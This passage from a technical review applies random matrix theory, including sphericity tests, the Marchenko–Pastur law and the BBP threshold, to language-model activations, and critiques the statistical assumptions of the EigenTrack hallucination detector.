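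John proposed a statistic for testing sphericity in 1971. In the notation of Ledoit and Wolf, where S is the sample covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal, it is

U = (1/p) tr[(S/((1/p) tr S) − I)²]

Dividing S by its average eigenvalue gives a matrix whose eigenvalues have mean 1. U is the average squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1, so it equals the variance of the sample eigenvalues divided by their squared mean. John showed that for normally distributed data, no other test that is unaffected by shifting, rescaling or rotating the data is better at detecting slight departures from sphericity.

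Ledoit and Wolf proved that when the number of dimensions p and the sample size n grow together, U approaches p/n + v, where v is the relative variance of the true eigenvalues and p/n is the contribution of sampling. Here n is the number of rows, or one fewer if the rows are centred. The Marchenko–Pastur law also has relative variance p/n. For 30 centred tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the sampling term is 4,096/29, or about 141, even if the true eigenvalues are all equal.

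The consequences for the participation ratio follow from substituting this result into PR = p/(1 + v). The measured ratio is about p/(1 + p/n + v), so

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n

If the true ratio is 50, the estimate is about 18 from 30 independent tokens and about 43 from 300. The longer text appears to have more than twice as many active directions, even though the underlying distribution is the same. Real differences are also harder to see in short texts, because with 30 tokens a true ratio of 100 gives an estimate of about 22, only slightly more than the 18 for a true ratio of 50.

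Chun and colleagues derive the same relation with an additional term, 1/Q, for experiments that record only Q neurons from a much larger population. In a language model, researchers can record every coordinate, so only the number of rows is a problem.

The answer also depends on which eigenvalues are included. In the noise example, the relative variance is about 141 across all 4,096 eigenvalues but only about 0.007 across the 29 nonzero ones. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are nearly equal.

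### Testing against sphericity

Ledoit and Wolf also worked out how much U varies by chance. For normally distributed noise, nU − p is approximately normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013) gives the resulting test, which subtracts 1 from nU − p, divides by 2, and compares the result with the usual normal cutoff. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejects sphericity when nU − p exceeds about 4.3.

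In 10,000 simulations per setting, the false-alarm rate was close to 5% except in the smallest samples, even when p was much larger than n. Ledoit and Wolf then made half the true eigenvalues twice as large as the other half. With 256 dimensions, the test detected this in 24% of samples of size 16, 54% at size 32, 96% at size 64 and nearly all at size 128. The number of dimensions mattered much less than the sample size, because the true relative variance of 0.11 shifts nU by 0.11n, while the standard deviation of nU is 2. With about 30 tokens, the test can therefore easily miss even a twofold difference in variance between half the directions and the other half.

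Their proof covers cases where p and n grow in proportion. In *Testing the sphericity of a covariance matrix*, Li and Yao (2015) extend it to cases where the dimensions far outnumber the observations, which is closer to what happens with a short answer. They also do not assume normality. The standard deviation stays at 2, but the mean becomes ν₄ − 2, where ν₄ is the average fourth power of the data after scaling to unit variance.

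For normal data ν₄ is 3, so the mean is 1 as before. For the Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, ν₄ is 6 and the mean becomes 4. With the cutoff still at 4.3, the test would reject pure noise about 44% of the time instead of 5%.

Differences between tokens can distort these summaries even more. *On structure testing for component covariance matrices of a high-dimensional mixture* (2017) proves that when the data come from a mixture of groups, John's test of sphericity almost always rejects in large samples, even if the overall covariance is spherical. Thirty nearly perpendicular token vectors of equal length have a participation ratio close to 30, but if half of them are three times as long as the others, the ratio is about 18. The directions are just as varied, so a low ratio may reflect only unequal token lengths.

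The older likelihood-ratio test compares the log of the average eigenvalue with the mean log eigenvalue. It fails when p exceeds n because some eigenvalues are then zero and have no logarithm. *On the sphericity test with large-dimensional observations* (2013) found that, with 64 observations, a standard corrected version was already unreliable once p exceeded about half of n. Li and Yao repair the test by using only the n nonzero eigenvalues and multiplying the difference between the two logs by p. For noise with p far larger than n, the resulting statistic has a mean of n/2 + n²/(6p) + (ν₄ − 2)/2 and a standard deviation of 1.

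### Correcting the bias

*Statistics of eigenvalue dispersion indices* (Watanabe, 2021) derives exact expectations for normally distributed noise at any sample size. The documentation for eigvaldisp, an R package implementing the results, gives the expected V_rel as (p + 2)/(pn + 2). Multiplying this by p − 1 gives the expected relative variance.

With five dimensions and 30 centred vectors, n is 29 and noise alone gives an expected relative variance of 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Spectrum B's value of 0.125 is below this expected value, so it would not be evidence that variance differs between directions. If B came from 100 vectors, the expected value would be 0.06 and B would be more than three standard deviations above it. A's value of 2.25 is far above what noise alone would produce in either case.

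| Summary | Expected value for normal noise | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue variance | σ⁴(p − 1)(p + 2)/(pn) | [(pn + 2)Σaᵢ² − (p + n + 1)(Σaᵢ)²]/[p²n(n − 1)(n + 2)] |
| Relative variance | (p − 1)(p + 2)/(pn + 2) | subtract p/n when p and n are large |
| V_rel | (p + 2)/(pn + 2) | [(pn + 2)V_rel − (p + 2)]/[p(n − 1)] |
| Participation ratio | about pn/(p + n) | average over distinct rows |

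Here σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction, and the aᵢ are the eigenvalues of the centred HᵀH before division by n. The corrected eigenvalue variance is right on average for any normal distribution, but the corrected V_rel is right on average only for noise and tends to be too low otherwise. For 30 vectors, the corrected V_rel corresponds to a relative variance of 2.16 for A and −0.07 for B. The negative value means that B's eigenvalues are more equal than those of typical noise.

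For noise, V_rel is close to 1/n for any large p. This agrees with Watanabe's conclusion that having many more variables than observations does little harm to the index. *An effect size for comparing the strength of morphological integration across studies* likewise reports that V_rel stays near zero for independent traits over a wide range of sample sizes. But with ten sampled answers, n is 9 after centring and V_rel for noise is still about 0.11, so detectors that use few rows need the correction.

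The participation ratio needs a different approach. Its denominator, the sum of squared eigenvalues, equals the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. For 30 rows of noise in 4,096 dimensions, these self-pairs account for about 99% of the sum, but they don't show whether different tokens share directions.

Chun and colleagues therefore average only over distinct rows, and also over distinct columns if the experiment recorded only some of the neurons. The estimates of the numerator and denominator are then right on average, but their ratio still has a small bias. The centred version needs at least four rows. On simulated data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, its estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

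They also tested the method on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 numbers per activation. They took the activation at the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages and calculated the ratio for smaller and smaller subsets. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low, although it still showed roughly how the ratio changed from layer to layer. Correcting for the number of rows removed most of this error. Correcting for columns made little difference, as expected when every coordinate is available.

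Subtracting 1/n from the reciprocal of the measured ratio is an alternative correction, but it is sensitive to small variations in the data when n is small. For 30 centred tokens of 4,096-dimensional noise, the measured ratio is 28.8, and the subtraction correctly gives 4,096. If the tokens' lengths varied by 3%, the measured ratio would be 28.7 and the corrected one about 2,700. Averaging over distinct rows largely avoids this error because it leaves out the self-pairs.

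Noise can also raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives the example of rows that are averages over a limited number of contexts. Each average contains random error in every direction, which flattens the spectrum. The variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 across the models compared there, so one fixed correction would not work for all of them. The solution is to split the contexts into two halves and calculate the covariance between the halves, where independent errors cancel on average. Chun and colleagues use the same idea for repeated recordings.

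These corrections assume that the rows are independent draws from a larger population. This assumption is reasonable for activations from randomly chosen prompts, but neighbouring tokens in one answer depend on each other, so 30 tokens may provide far less information than 30 independent observations. Arguably, a score such as D-Score describes only the text at hand, not a larger population. In that case there is no bias to correct, but scores from texts of different lengths are still not directly comparable.

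## The Marchenko–Pastur law as a noise baseline

John's statistic compares the relative variance of the eigenvalues with its value for noise. The Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law describes the entire eigenvalue spectrum of noise, so it also gives a limit on how large the largest eigenvalue is likely to be by chance. An eigenvalue well above that limit is evidence that the data vary more in one direction than in the others.

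### The law and its assumptions

Let H be an activation matrix with N rows and d columns, and let C = HᵀH/N. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967 that the eigenvalues of C settle into a fixed distribution under these conditions:

- The entries of H are independent of each other, both within a row and between rows.
- They all come from the same distribution, with mean zero and variance σ².
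- N and d both go to infinity, while the aspect ratio d/N approaches a fixed positive number q.

The entries do not have to be normally distributed. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, also assume that the average fourth power of the entries is finite, which rules out distributions with very frequent extreme values. The limiting density is

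ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πσ²qλ) for λ between λ₋ and λ₊

where λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)². The range from λ₋ to λ₊ is the bulk, and λ₋ and λ₊ are its edges. The law has mean σ² and variance σ⁴q. In pure noise the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge, so a large matrix has no strays.

When q is greater than 1, there are more dimensions than vectors, so a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The density above then covers only the nonzero eigenvalues, and the area under it is 1/q instead of 1.

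For 400 vectors of noise with 100 numbers each and σ² = 1, q is 0.25 and √q is 0.5, so the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The eigenvalues have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The density peaks at 0.45 and falls slowly to the right, and half of the eigenvalues are below 0.916. The true variance is 1 in every direction, yet the largest sample eigenvalue is about nine times the smallest.

A short answer has a very different aspect ratio. With 30 tokens and 4,096 numbers per activation, q is about 137. If σ² is 1, the law puts the 30 nonzero eigenvalues between 114 and 161.

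### Why noise has unequal eigenvalues

In the 100-by-400 example, the true covariance between any two coordinates is zero. With 400 sample vectors, the estimates for the 4,950 pairs of coordinates are typically off by about 0.05 each. If the noise is normal, the estimated variances are off by about 0.07 each.

The sample variance along any direction chosen in advance is also off by only about 0.07. But the leading eigenvector depends on the sample, because it is the direction in the 100-dimensional space along which the sample varies most. With so many directions available, there is one in which thousands of small errors add up, and the sample variance along it is near 2.25. In another direction, the errors combine to reduce the variance to about 0.25.

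The same errors account for the variance of the law. The average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 equals the sum of the squared entries of C − I, divided by 100. The 9,900 off-diagonal entries contribute about 1/400 each, and the 100 diagonal entries about 2/400 each. The total is 25.25, so the average is 0.2525, close to q. With 10,000 vectors instead of 400, the errors would be much smaller and the edges would be 0.81 and 1.21.

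### Adding a direction that is not noise

The spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed, adds structure to the noise. With one spike, the true covariance matrix is

Σ = σ²I + θuuᵀ

where u is a direction of length one and θ is the extra variance along it. The true eigenvalue in that direction is ℓ = σ² + θ, and all the others are σ². *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes the first term as noise that contaminates every coordinate equally and the second as variation from some underlying correlated structure.

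A few spikes make no difference to the limiting shape of the bulk. As *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) explains, their effect is on the largest eigenvalues, and even there a spike has to be strong enough. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp threshold, now known by their initials as the BBP transition. A sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if

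θ > σ²√q, or equivalently ℓ > σ²(1 + √q)

If the spike exceeds this threshold, the sample eigenvalue approaches ℓ(1 + qσ²/(ℓ − σ²)). Otherwise, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches the upper edge, as it would in pure noise.

Baik and colleagues proved this for complex normal data with at least as many vectors as dimensions. They write the threshold as 1 + 1/γ, which equals 1 + √q because γ² is the number of vectors divided by the number of dimensions. Baik and Silverstein proved the same threshold and position for real and complex data, normal or not, and for every q. *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008) gives the threshold for several spikes at once, with each true eigenvalue above it producing one sample eigenvalue outside the bulk.

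The threshold and the position fit together neatly. With σ² = 1, substituting ℓ = 1 + θ into the position formula gives

(1 + θ)(1 + q/θ) = 1 + q + θ + q/θ

The smallest value of θ + q/θ is 2√q, at θ = √q. There the whole expression equals 1 + q + 2√q, or (1 + √q)², which is the upper edge. So a spike at the threshold lands exactly on the edge, and stronger spikes land beyond it.

In the 100-by-400 example, the threshold is ℓ = 1.5. A true eigenvalue of 3 has θ = 2 and appears near 1 + 0.25 + 2 + 0.125 = 3.375, far outside the bulk. A true eigenvalue of 1.3 has θ = 0.3 and produces no sample eigenvalue outside the bulk. The position formula does not apply below the threshold, so the 2.38 it gives for this eigenvalue is not valid. The largest sample eigenvalue is near 2.25 with or without that direction.

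These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but Baik and Silverstein found that they work reasonably well at modest sizes. With 100 dimensions, 200 vectors and true eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the theory gives sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. One simulated sample of normal data had 3.55 and 4.66, and one made only of the numbers −1 and 1 had 3.62 and 4.71.

With short texts, even high-variance directions can be hard to detect. For 30 independent vectors of 4,096 numbers, √q is 11.7, so a direction needs more than 12.7 times the noise variance to separate from the bulk. A direction with 21 times the noise variance would produce an eigenvalue near 164, only about 2% above the bulk's upper edge of 161.

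Ettori and colleagues give a different threshold in the EigenTrack paper. They define θ as the extra variance, as above, but require θ > σ²(1 + √q), which they describe as equivalent to a true eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √q)². In the example, the first condition requires a true eigenvalue above 2.5 and the second requires one above 2.25, while the correct threshold is 1.5. The mistake probably comes from using one symbol for two quantities. In the thesis, Ettori derives the threshold using θ for the whole eigenvalue in units of σ², and 1 + √q is correct for that quantity. Under the printed rule, a true eigenvalue of 2 would be undetectable, although it appears near 2.5.

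### Detecting a direction and estimating it

A sample eigenvalue outside the bulk shows that some direction has extra variance, but the sample eigenvector may estimate that direction poorly. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) calls this eigenvector inconsistency and describes it as the least recognised of the problems with high-dimensional principal component analysis. With σ² = 1, the squared cosine of the angle between the true and sample directions approaches (1 − q/θ²)/(1 + q/θ). For the true eigenvalue of 3 in the example, the limit is 0.83, an angle of about 24 degrees. For a true eigenvalue of 1.6, just past the threshold, the angle is about 62 degrees.

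The best cutoff therefore depends on its purpose. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) proves that the edge of the bulk is too low a cutoff for removing noise from a matrix by discarding its small singular values. The directions of components just above the edge are so inaccurate that keeping them adds more error than it removes. At q = 0.25, the optimal cutoff for eigenvalues is 3.09σ², compared with an edge of 2.25σ². A true eigenvalue of 2.5σ² appears near 2.92σ², so it is detectable, but discarding its component makes the cleaned matrix more accurate. The edge is the more relevant limit for a failure detector, which only has to detect that structure is present.

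### Chance variation at the edge

In a finite sample of noise, the largest eigenvalue is sometimes above the edge and sometimes below it. Its distribution, after centring and rescaling, approaches the Tracy–Widom distribution, which is skewed to the right. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, gives constants that make the approximation accurate for small matrices. For σ² = 1, they are

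centre = (√(N − ½) + √(d − ½))²/N

scale = (√(N − ½) + √(d − ½)) × (1/√(N − ½) + 1/√(d − ½))^(1/3)/N

In the 100-by-400 example, the centre is 2.244 and the scale is 0.040. The median of the Tracy–Widom distribution is −1.27, so half of all noise samples have a largest eigenvalue below 2.244 − 1.27 × 0.040, or about 2.19. The 95th percentile, 0.98, corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.28, and the 99th, 2.02, corresponds to 2.32.

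Roughly one noise sample in seven has an eigenvalue above the edge of 2.25, so a detector that counts everything beyond the edge would report a false spike in about one in seven noise samples. Raising the cutoff to 2.28 would reduce the rate to 5%. Ma simulated 40,000 noise matrices of this size and found 95.1% of the largest eigenvalues below the theoretical 95% point. Even for 2-by-2 matrices, the figure was 95.3%.

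Ma's calculations are for normal data. Soshnikov's *A Note on Universality of the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalues* extends the limit to other distributions, but only for matrices that are nearly square. El Karoui's *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* (2008) shows that for normal data the limit also holds when the dimensions far outnumber the vectors, as they do in short texts, or the reverse. With 30 vectors of 4,096 numbers, the 95% point is about 162.

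Chance variation also blurs the BBP threshold. A true eigenvalue of 1.6 should produce a sample eigenvalue near 2.27, outside the bulk but still below the 95% point for noise. Strong spikes are easier to distinguish, though they vary more from sample to sample. Baik and colleagues found that this variation shrinks as N^(−2/3) at the edge but only as N^(−1/2) for a spike beyond it. For real normal data, the eigenvalue near 3.375 has a standard deviation of about 0.2, four times that of the largest noise eigenvalue.

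A test that uses all the sample eigenvalues can detect a spike below the threshold, but only slightly more often than it gives a false alarm on pure noise. If one true eigenvalue in the example is 1.3 and the rest are 1, John's test rejects sphericity in about 7% of samples, compared with 5% for pure noise.

### Estimating the noise variance

All these limits are proportional to σ², which researchers usually have to estimate from the same eigenvalues they want to test. The simplest estimate is the average eigenvalue, which is correct on average for noise but is inflated by spikes. If one of 100 true eigenvalues is 3 and the rest are 1, the estimate rises only from 1 to 1.02. If that eigenvalue is 300, which a massive activation could easily produce, the estimate rises to 3.99 and the upper edge to nearly 9. A second spike at 3.375 would then look like noise.

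The median is much less sensitive than the mean to a few large eigenvalues, but it underestimates σ² because the MP law is skewed and its median is below its mean. At q = 0.25 the median is 0.916σ², and using it directly as the estimate of σ² puts the upper edge at 2.06σ² instead of 2.25σ². About 2% of the noise eigenvalues lie between those two values, so counting the eigenvalues above the estimated edge would give about two false spikes in a typical matrix of pure noise. Gavish and Donoho correct for this by dividing the observed median by the median of the MP law with the same q and σ² = 1.

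Another option is to remove the spikes one at a time. Ma tests the largest eigenvalue first. If it is too large to be noise, Ma re-estimates σ² from the average of the remaining eigenvalues before testing the next. Ma illustrates this with the marks of 88 students in five subjects, but the method is the same for activations. The table shows each estimate and the resulting upper edge for the 100-by-400 example.

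| Estimate of σ² | Pure noise | One true eigenvalue of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average eigenvalue | 1.00, edge 2.25 | 3.99, edge 8.98 |
| Median eigenvalue | 0.92, edge 2.06 | 0.92, edge 2.08 |
| Median divided by 0.916 | 1.00, edge 2.25 | 1.01, edge 2.27 |
| Average after removing spikes | 1.00, edge 2.25 | 1.00, edge 2.24 |

The median needs care when q is above 2, because more than half of the eigenvalues are zero, which makes the median zero too. For a short text, it makes sense to use the Gram matrix HHᵀ/d instead. Its noise eigenvalues follow the MP law with aspect ratio N/d, which is below 1, so none are forced to be zero.

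In a chapter on compressing neural networks, Ettori describes a two-step estimate of σ². The initial value is the median eigenvalue, or another quantile between the 40th and 60th percentiles. σ² is then adjusted to minimise the squared difference between the eigenvalue histogram and the MP density inside the bulk. For the noise in the example, the 40th and 60th percentiles are about 0.77 and 1.08, so the initial estimate of the upper edge would fall between 1.73 and 2.43.

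Ettori recommends a higher starting quantile as a way to classify more directions as noise. This suggests that the result depends on the starting point, which would not matter if the second step always found the best fit. If so, the cutoff depends partly on the user's choice of quantile and not only on the noise. The chapter on detecting hallucinations gives no method for estimating σ².

All of these estimates assume that the noise has the same variance in every direction. When the noise is correlated, a single σ² cannot describe it. *ScreeNOT* (2020) handles that case by using the observed singular values to estimate the cutoff for removing noise, without assuming the MP law.

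### Comparing a whole spectrum with the law

The number of eigenvalues above the edge is easy to interpret, but it doesn't reflect how far above the edge they are or anything inside the bulk. Ettori and colleagues therefore also measure the difference between the observed spectrum and the MP law in two ways.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the 1-Wasserstein distance both measure how far the observed eigenvalue density p(λ) is from the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) density ρ(λ). The KL divergence, ∫ p(λ) ln[p(λ)/ρ(λ)] dλ, averages the log of the ratio between the two densities, giving most weight to regions with many observed eigenvalues. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the eigenvalues would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To compute it, one sorts the observed eigenvalues and averages their distances from the matching quantiles of the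 MP law.

A serious technical problem with KL divergence here is that a single eigenvalue beyond the MP edge makes it infinite, although such eigenvalues are the main evidence of structure. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) defines the divergence only when the first distribution puts no probability where the second puts none, and the MP density is zero outside the bulk. A finite list of eigenvalues also has no density until it is binned or smoothed.

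With bins, the divergence is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ), where pₖ is the observed share of eigenvalues in bin k and mₖ is the share under the MP law. An implementation has to handle bins where mₖ is zero, for instance by discarding the eigenvalues outside the bulk or by replacing zero with a small floor. Suppose 99 of 100 eigenvalues match the MP law exactly and one is at 3.375. Discarding the outlier gives a divergence of zero, the same as if all 100 matched. A floor of 10⁻³ gives 0.01, a floor of 10⁻⁶ gives 0.08, and a floor of 10⁻¹² gives 0.22.

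The next table compares idealised spectra of 100 eigenvalues, with σ² = 1, q = 0.25 and bins of width 0.1.

| Spectrum | Eigenvalues above 2.25 | KL, floor 10⁻⁶ | KL, floor 10⁻¹² | 1-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MP law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% MP law, one at 3.375 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.024 |
| 99% MP law, one at 300 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 2.99 |
| All eigenvalues equal to 1 | 0 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 0.42 |

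KL divergence depends only on the share of eigenvalues in each bin, so it is the same for an outlier at 3.375 as for one at 300. When the bulk fits well, it is not much more informative than a count of outliers. Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the size of the outlier and needs no bins or floor, but one very large eigenvalue can dominate it. The 2-Wasserstein distance is even more sensitive to outliers because it squares the gaps between quantiles before averaging. *Eigenvalue variance bounds for covariance matrices* (2013) uses this distance to bound how quickly the spectrum of noise approaches the MP law.

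A large distance from the MP law is not enough to show that activations have low-rank structure. The eigenvalues in the last row are all equal, so no direction dominates, yet by both distances they are further from the MP law than a spectrum with a clear spike at 3.375. Noise in a finite sample produces eigenvalues with a particular spread, and a spectrum can differ from the MP law by having too little spread as well as too much.

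The choice of bins also affects KL divergence. A single bin covering the whole bulk gives a divergence of zero for any spectrum inside it. Once the bins are so narrow that each occupied one contains a single eigenvalue, halving their width adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to the divergence, even for pure noise. With only 30 nonzero eigenvalues, there may be no bin width narrow enough to show the shape of the spectrum but wide enough to avoid this effect.

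For short texts, q is above 1, and the MP density as Ettori and colleagues print it has a total area of only 1/q. Comparing it with a histogram of the nonzero eigenvalues, scaled to a total of one, adds ln q to the divergence, or about 4.9 for 30 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. This extra amount changes with the number of tokens, regardless of the text's content. Dividing the density by its area removes it.

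An error in σ² can affect these distances more than the structure they are meant to measure. If the data are pure noise but the researcher uses the uncorrected median as σ², every quantile of the fitted MP law is about 8% too low. The 1-Wasserstein distance is then 0.084, more than three times the 0.024 that the spike at 3.375 produces when σ² is correct. Doubling every activation also quadruples the Wasserstein distance, unless the researcher first divides the eigenvalues by σ².

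The EigenTrack paper and both versions of Ettori's thesis give KL divergence only as a formula, with no bin width, floor or rule for eigenvalues outside the bulk. A classifier can adapt to any convention that stays the same between training and use, so the omission does not invalidate the detector. But it makes the divergence values hard to reproduce, and it weakens the claim that hallucinated text is closer to noise because its KL divergence is lower. With a small floor, a lower value could mean that fewer eigenvalues are outside the bulk, but if the code discards those eigenvalues, a lower value could reflect only a difference in the bulk's shape.

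## Whether the noise baseline fits real activations

A researcher who measures how far a spectrum lies from the MP law assumes that activations without meaningful structure would follow it. The law requires the entries of the activation matrix to be independent and have the same variance. Language model activations break both conditions, often for reasons that have little to do with whether the text is true.

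### The argument for the MP law

Ettori and colleagues argue that the Marchenko–Pastur law applies to EigenTrack's sliding windows because transformers normalise activations in every block, which they take to centre the activations and equalise their variance. They also argue that weight decay and the Adam optimiser, both standard in training, make weight matrices nearly orthogonal, so different dimensions are only weakly correlated. Since each vector has thousands of dimensions, they expect the matrices to be large enough for asymptotic results to be accurate. Ettori's thesis goes further and models each layer's activations as random samples from a roughly isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has about the same variance in every direction.

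The thesis is more cautious elsewhere. It says that deep networks "rarely behave like pure noise" and lists as a limitation that the MP law may fit some architectures and training methods better than others.

A baseline can be useful even if no real activations follow it, as long as it describes what would remain if the structure of interest disappeared. But then the argument has to hold for what remains, and none of its steps is fully justified.

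### Normalisation, correlation and width

Layer normalisation works on one token at a time, so it cannot make dimensions uncorrelated or tokens independent. For example, if every token's activation is either a or −a, where a is a vector whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, normalisation leaves the activations unchanged and all their variance lies along one direction. Normalisation fixes the length of each token's vector, and therefore the sum of the eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance matrix, but not how that sum is divided among them.

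Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, make a similar point about batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate across a batch of inputs. This rescaling preserves the average eigenvalue but not the higher moments, so the eigenvalues can still be very unequal.

Orthogonal weights would not remove correlations either. If the activations entering a layer have covariance Σ and the layer multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix W, the output covariance WΣWᵀ has the same eigenvalues as Σ. It is also doubtful that the weights are near-orthogonal. Ettori and colleagues cite *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* for this claim, but a low-rank matrix is far from orthogonal because it maps many directions to zero.

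Weak correlation between coordinates is not enough for the baseline to fit, because small correlations add up. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates fall into two halves, with a correlation of 0.01 between coordinates in the same half and −0.01 between coordinates in different halves. The true covariance matrix then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4,095 × 0.01, or about 42, well above the threshold of 12.7 for detecting a direction from 30 independent tokens.

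A wider layer helps only by adding columns to the matrix. The number of rows depends on how many tokens the detector collects, and EigenTrack's window has about 30.

### A window of 30 tokens

With 30 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and σ² = 1, q is 136.5 and more than 99% of the eigenvalues are zero. Under the law, the other 30 fall between 114 and 161, with a mean of 136.5 and a standard deviation of 11.7, so the nonzero spectrum of noise in a window of this shape is nearly flat.

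This makes the comparison with the MP law much less informative than it sounds. If all 30 eigenvalues were equal to 136.5, their 1-Wasserstein distance from the law would be about 10, or 7% of the mean. By the triangle inequality, the distance of any spectrum with the same mean from the MP law differs from the mean absolute deviation of its eigenvalues by at most this amount. For example, if one direction has half the variance and the other 29 share the rest equally, the mean absolute deviation is 93% of the mean, so the distance from the MP law must be between 86% and 101% of the mean.

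The Wasserstein distance from the MP law here mostly measures how spread out the eigenvalues are. Their average distance from their mean is almost the same number, and computing it requires no random matrix theory. Including the 4,066 zeros would not help, because they match in both spectra and would only lower the Wasserstein distance.

The relative variance of the N nonzero eigenvalues also depends on the number of active directions. If the rows are independent and the true covariance has participation ratio D, this variance is about N/D. For D = 50 it is 0.6, compared with 0.007 for noise.

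EigenTrack joins activations from several layers, which makes q even larger. With eight layers of 4,096 numbers each, q is 1,092 and the law predicts eigenvalues between 1,027 and 1,159. But the layers are not independent, because each one adds an update to the vector it receives from the layer below. In the extreme case of eight identical copies of one noisy layer, the eigenvalues would range from about 914 to 1,287, well beyond both predicted edges, even though the data would be pure noise.

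### Dependence between tokens

Correlation between neighbouring tokens is a bigger problem. Suppose each coordinate is noise, independent of the other coordinates, but has a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent tokens, 0.25 between tokens two apart, 0.125 between tokens three apart, and so on. The value 0.5 is only for illustration.

With far more dimensions than tokens, the Gram matrix divided by d is close to the matrix of these correlations. In a long window, its largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which neighbouring tokens move together, and it equals

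1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

The smallest belongs to a pattern that changes sign at every token:

1 − 2(0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 − …) = 1/3

The eigenvalues therefore range over a factor of 9, although the vectors contain no meaning. A window of 30 tokens comes close to these limits, with eigenvalues between 0.33 and 2.95. On the scale of the previous example, that is from 46 to 402, whereas the MP law predicts a range of 114 to 161. About nine of the 30 eigenvalues are above that range, 18 are below it, and three are inside it. A detector that counted eigenvalues above the upper edge would report nine meaningful directions.

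If the correlation between consecutive tokens fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the factor of 9 would shrink to 3.4. By the reasoning behind EigenTrack, this would look like a drift toward noise, even though the only change was that the tokens had become less alike. A switch from prose to a list of names might make them less alike in this way.

Real activations depend on each other in this way. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average inner product between activations at two positions, after standardising the activations to mean zero and average squared length one. They tested two Gemma 2 models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and the small Pythia-160M on standard collections of English text. The correlations decayed slowly with distance, and their sum over all distances grew with depth in every model. In the long-window formula used above, the leading eigenvalue is one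 plus twice this sum, excluding distance zero. A deeper layer should therefore have a larger leading eigenvalue simply because its activations change more slowly.

Part of the correlation is a component common to the whole text. Only this component remained when Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens, and subtracting each text's average activation removes it. After the subtraction, the correlations levelled off in the second half of the network instead of growing steadily with depth. Centring each window should therefore reduce the correlation, but it does not make the tokens independent.

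They traced much of the remaining correlation to features that stay active over many tokens. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Removing one persistent feature reduced the correlations within its active stretch by 3% to 13%, while removing an active but short-lived one reduced them by less than 1%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that the signal along such directions fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

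Persistent features probably carry meaning, such as the topic of a passage, but this doesn't make the baseline suitable, because a false account of a battle can stay on topic for as long as a true one. In a small transformer that Cagnetta and Acevedo trained on artificial sentences, activations at different positions were correlated even before training, because attention at that stage blends the earlier tokens almost equally.

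In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's activation is a combination of the activations before it. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Any 500 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would account for 12%, but independent tokens would produce far less than 80%. They also found that the strength of the correlations varies with position in the text, and that activations occupy more dimensions later in the text. A noise model that fits tokens 1 to 30 might therefore be wrong for tokens 301 to 330.

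### Networks with random weights

The MP law is perhaps most likely to fit the activations of an untrained network. Pennington and Worah studied a single layer, Y = f(WX), where the weights W and the inputs X are independent Gaussian noise and f is a nonlinear function with mean zero. Ettori and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for applying random matrix theory to neural networks.

Pennington and Worah proved that the limiting spectrum of YYᵀ depends on f only through two numbers, η and ζ. η is the average of f² over Gaussian inputs, and ζ is the square of the average slope of f, scaled by the size of the inputs. When ζ = 0, as for a shifted absolute-value function, the spectrum follows the MP law. When f is linear, ζ equals η, and the spectrum is wider than the MP law and matches that of a product of two random matrices. The shifted ReLU, a common nonlinearity that sets negative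 inputs to zero, has ζ = 0.733 when η = 1, so its spectrum does not follow the MP law either.

The size of the departure follows from expanding their equation to second order. With η = 1, n₀ inputs, n₁ outputs and m samples, the relative variance of the eigenvalues is

n₁/m + ζ²n₁/n₀

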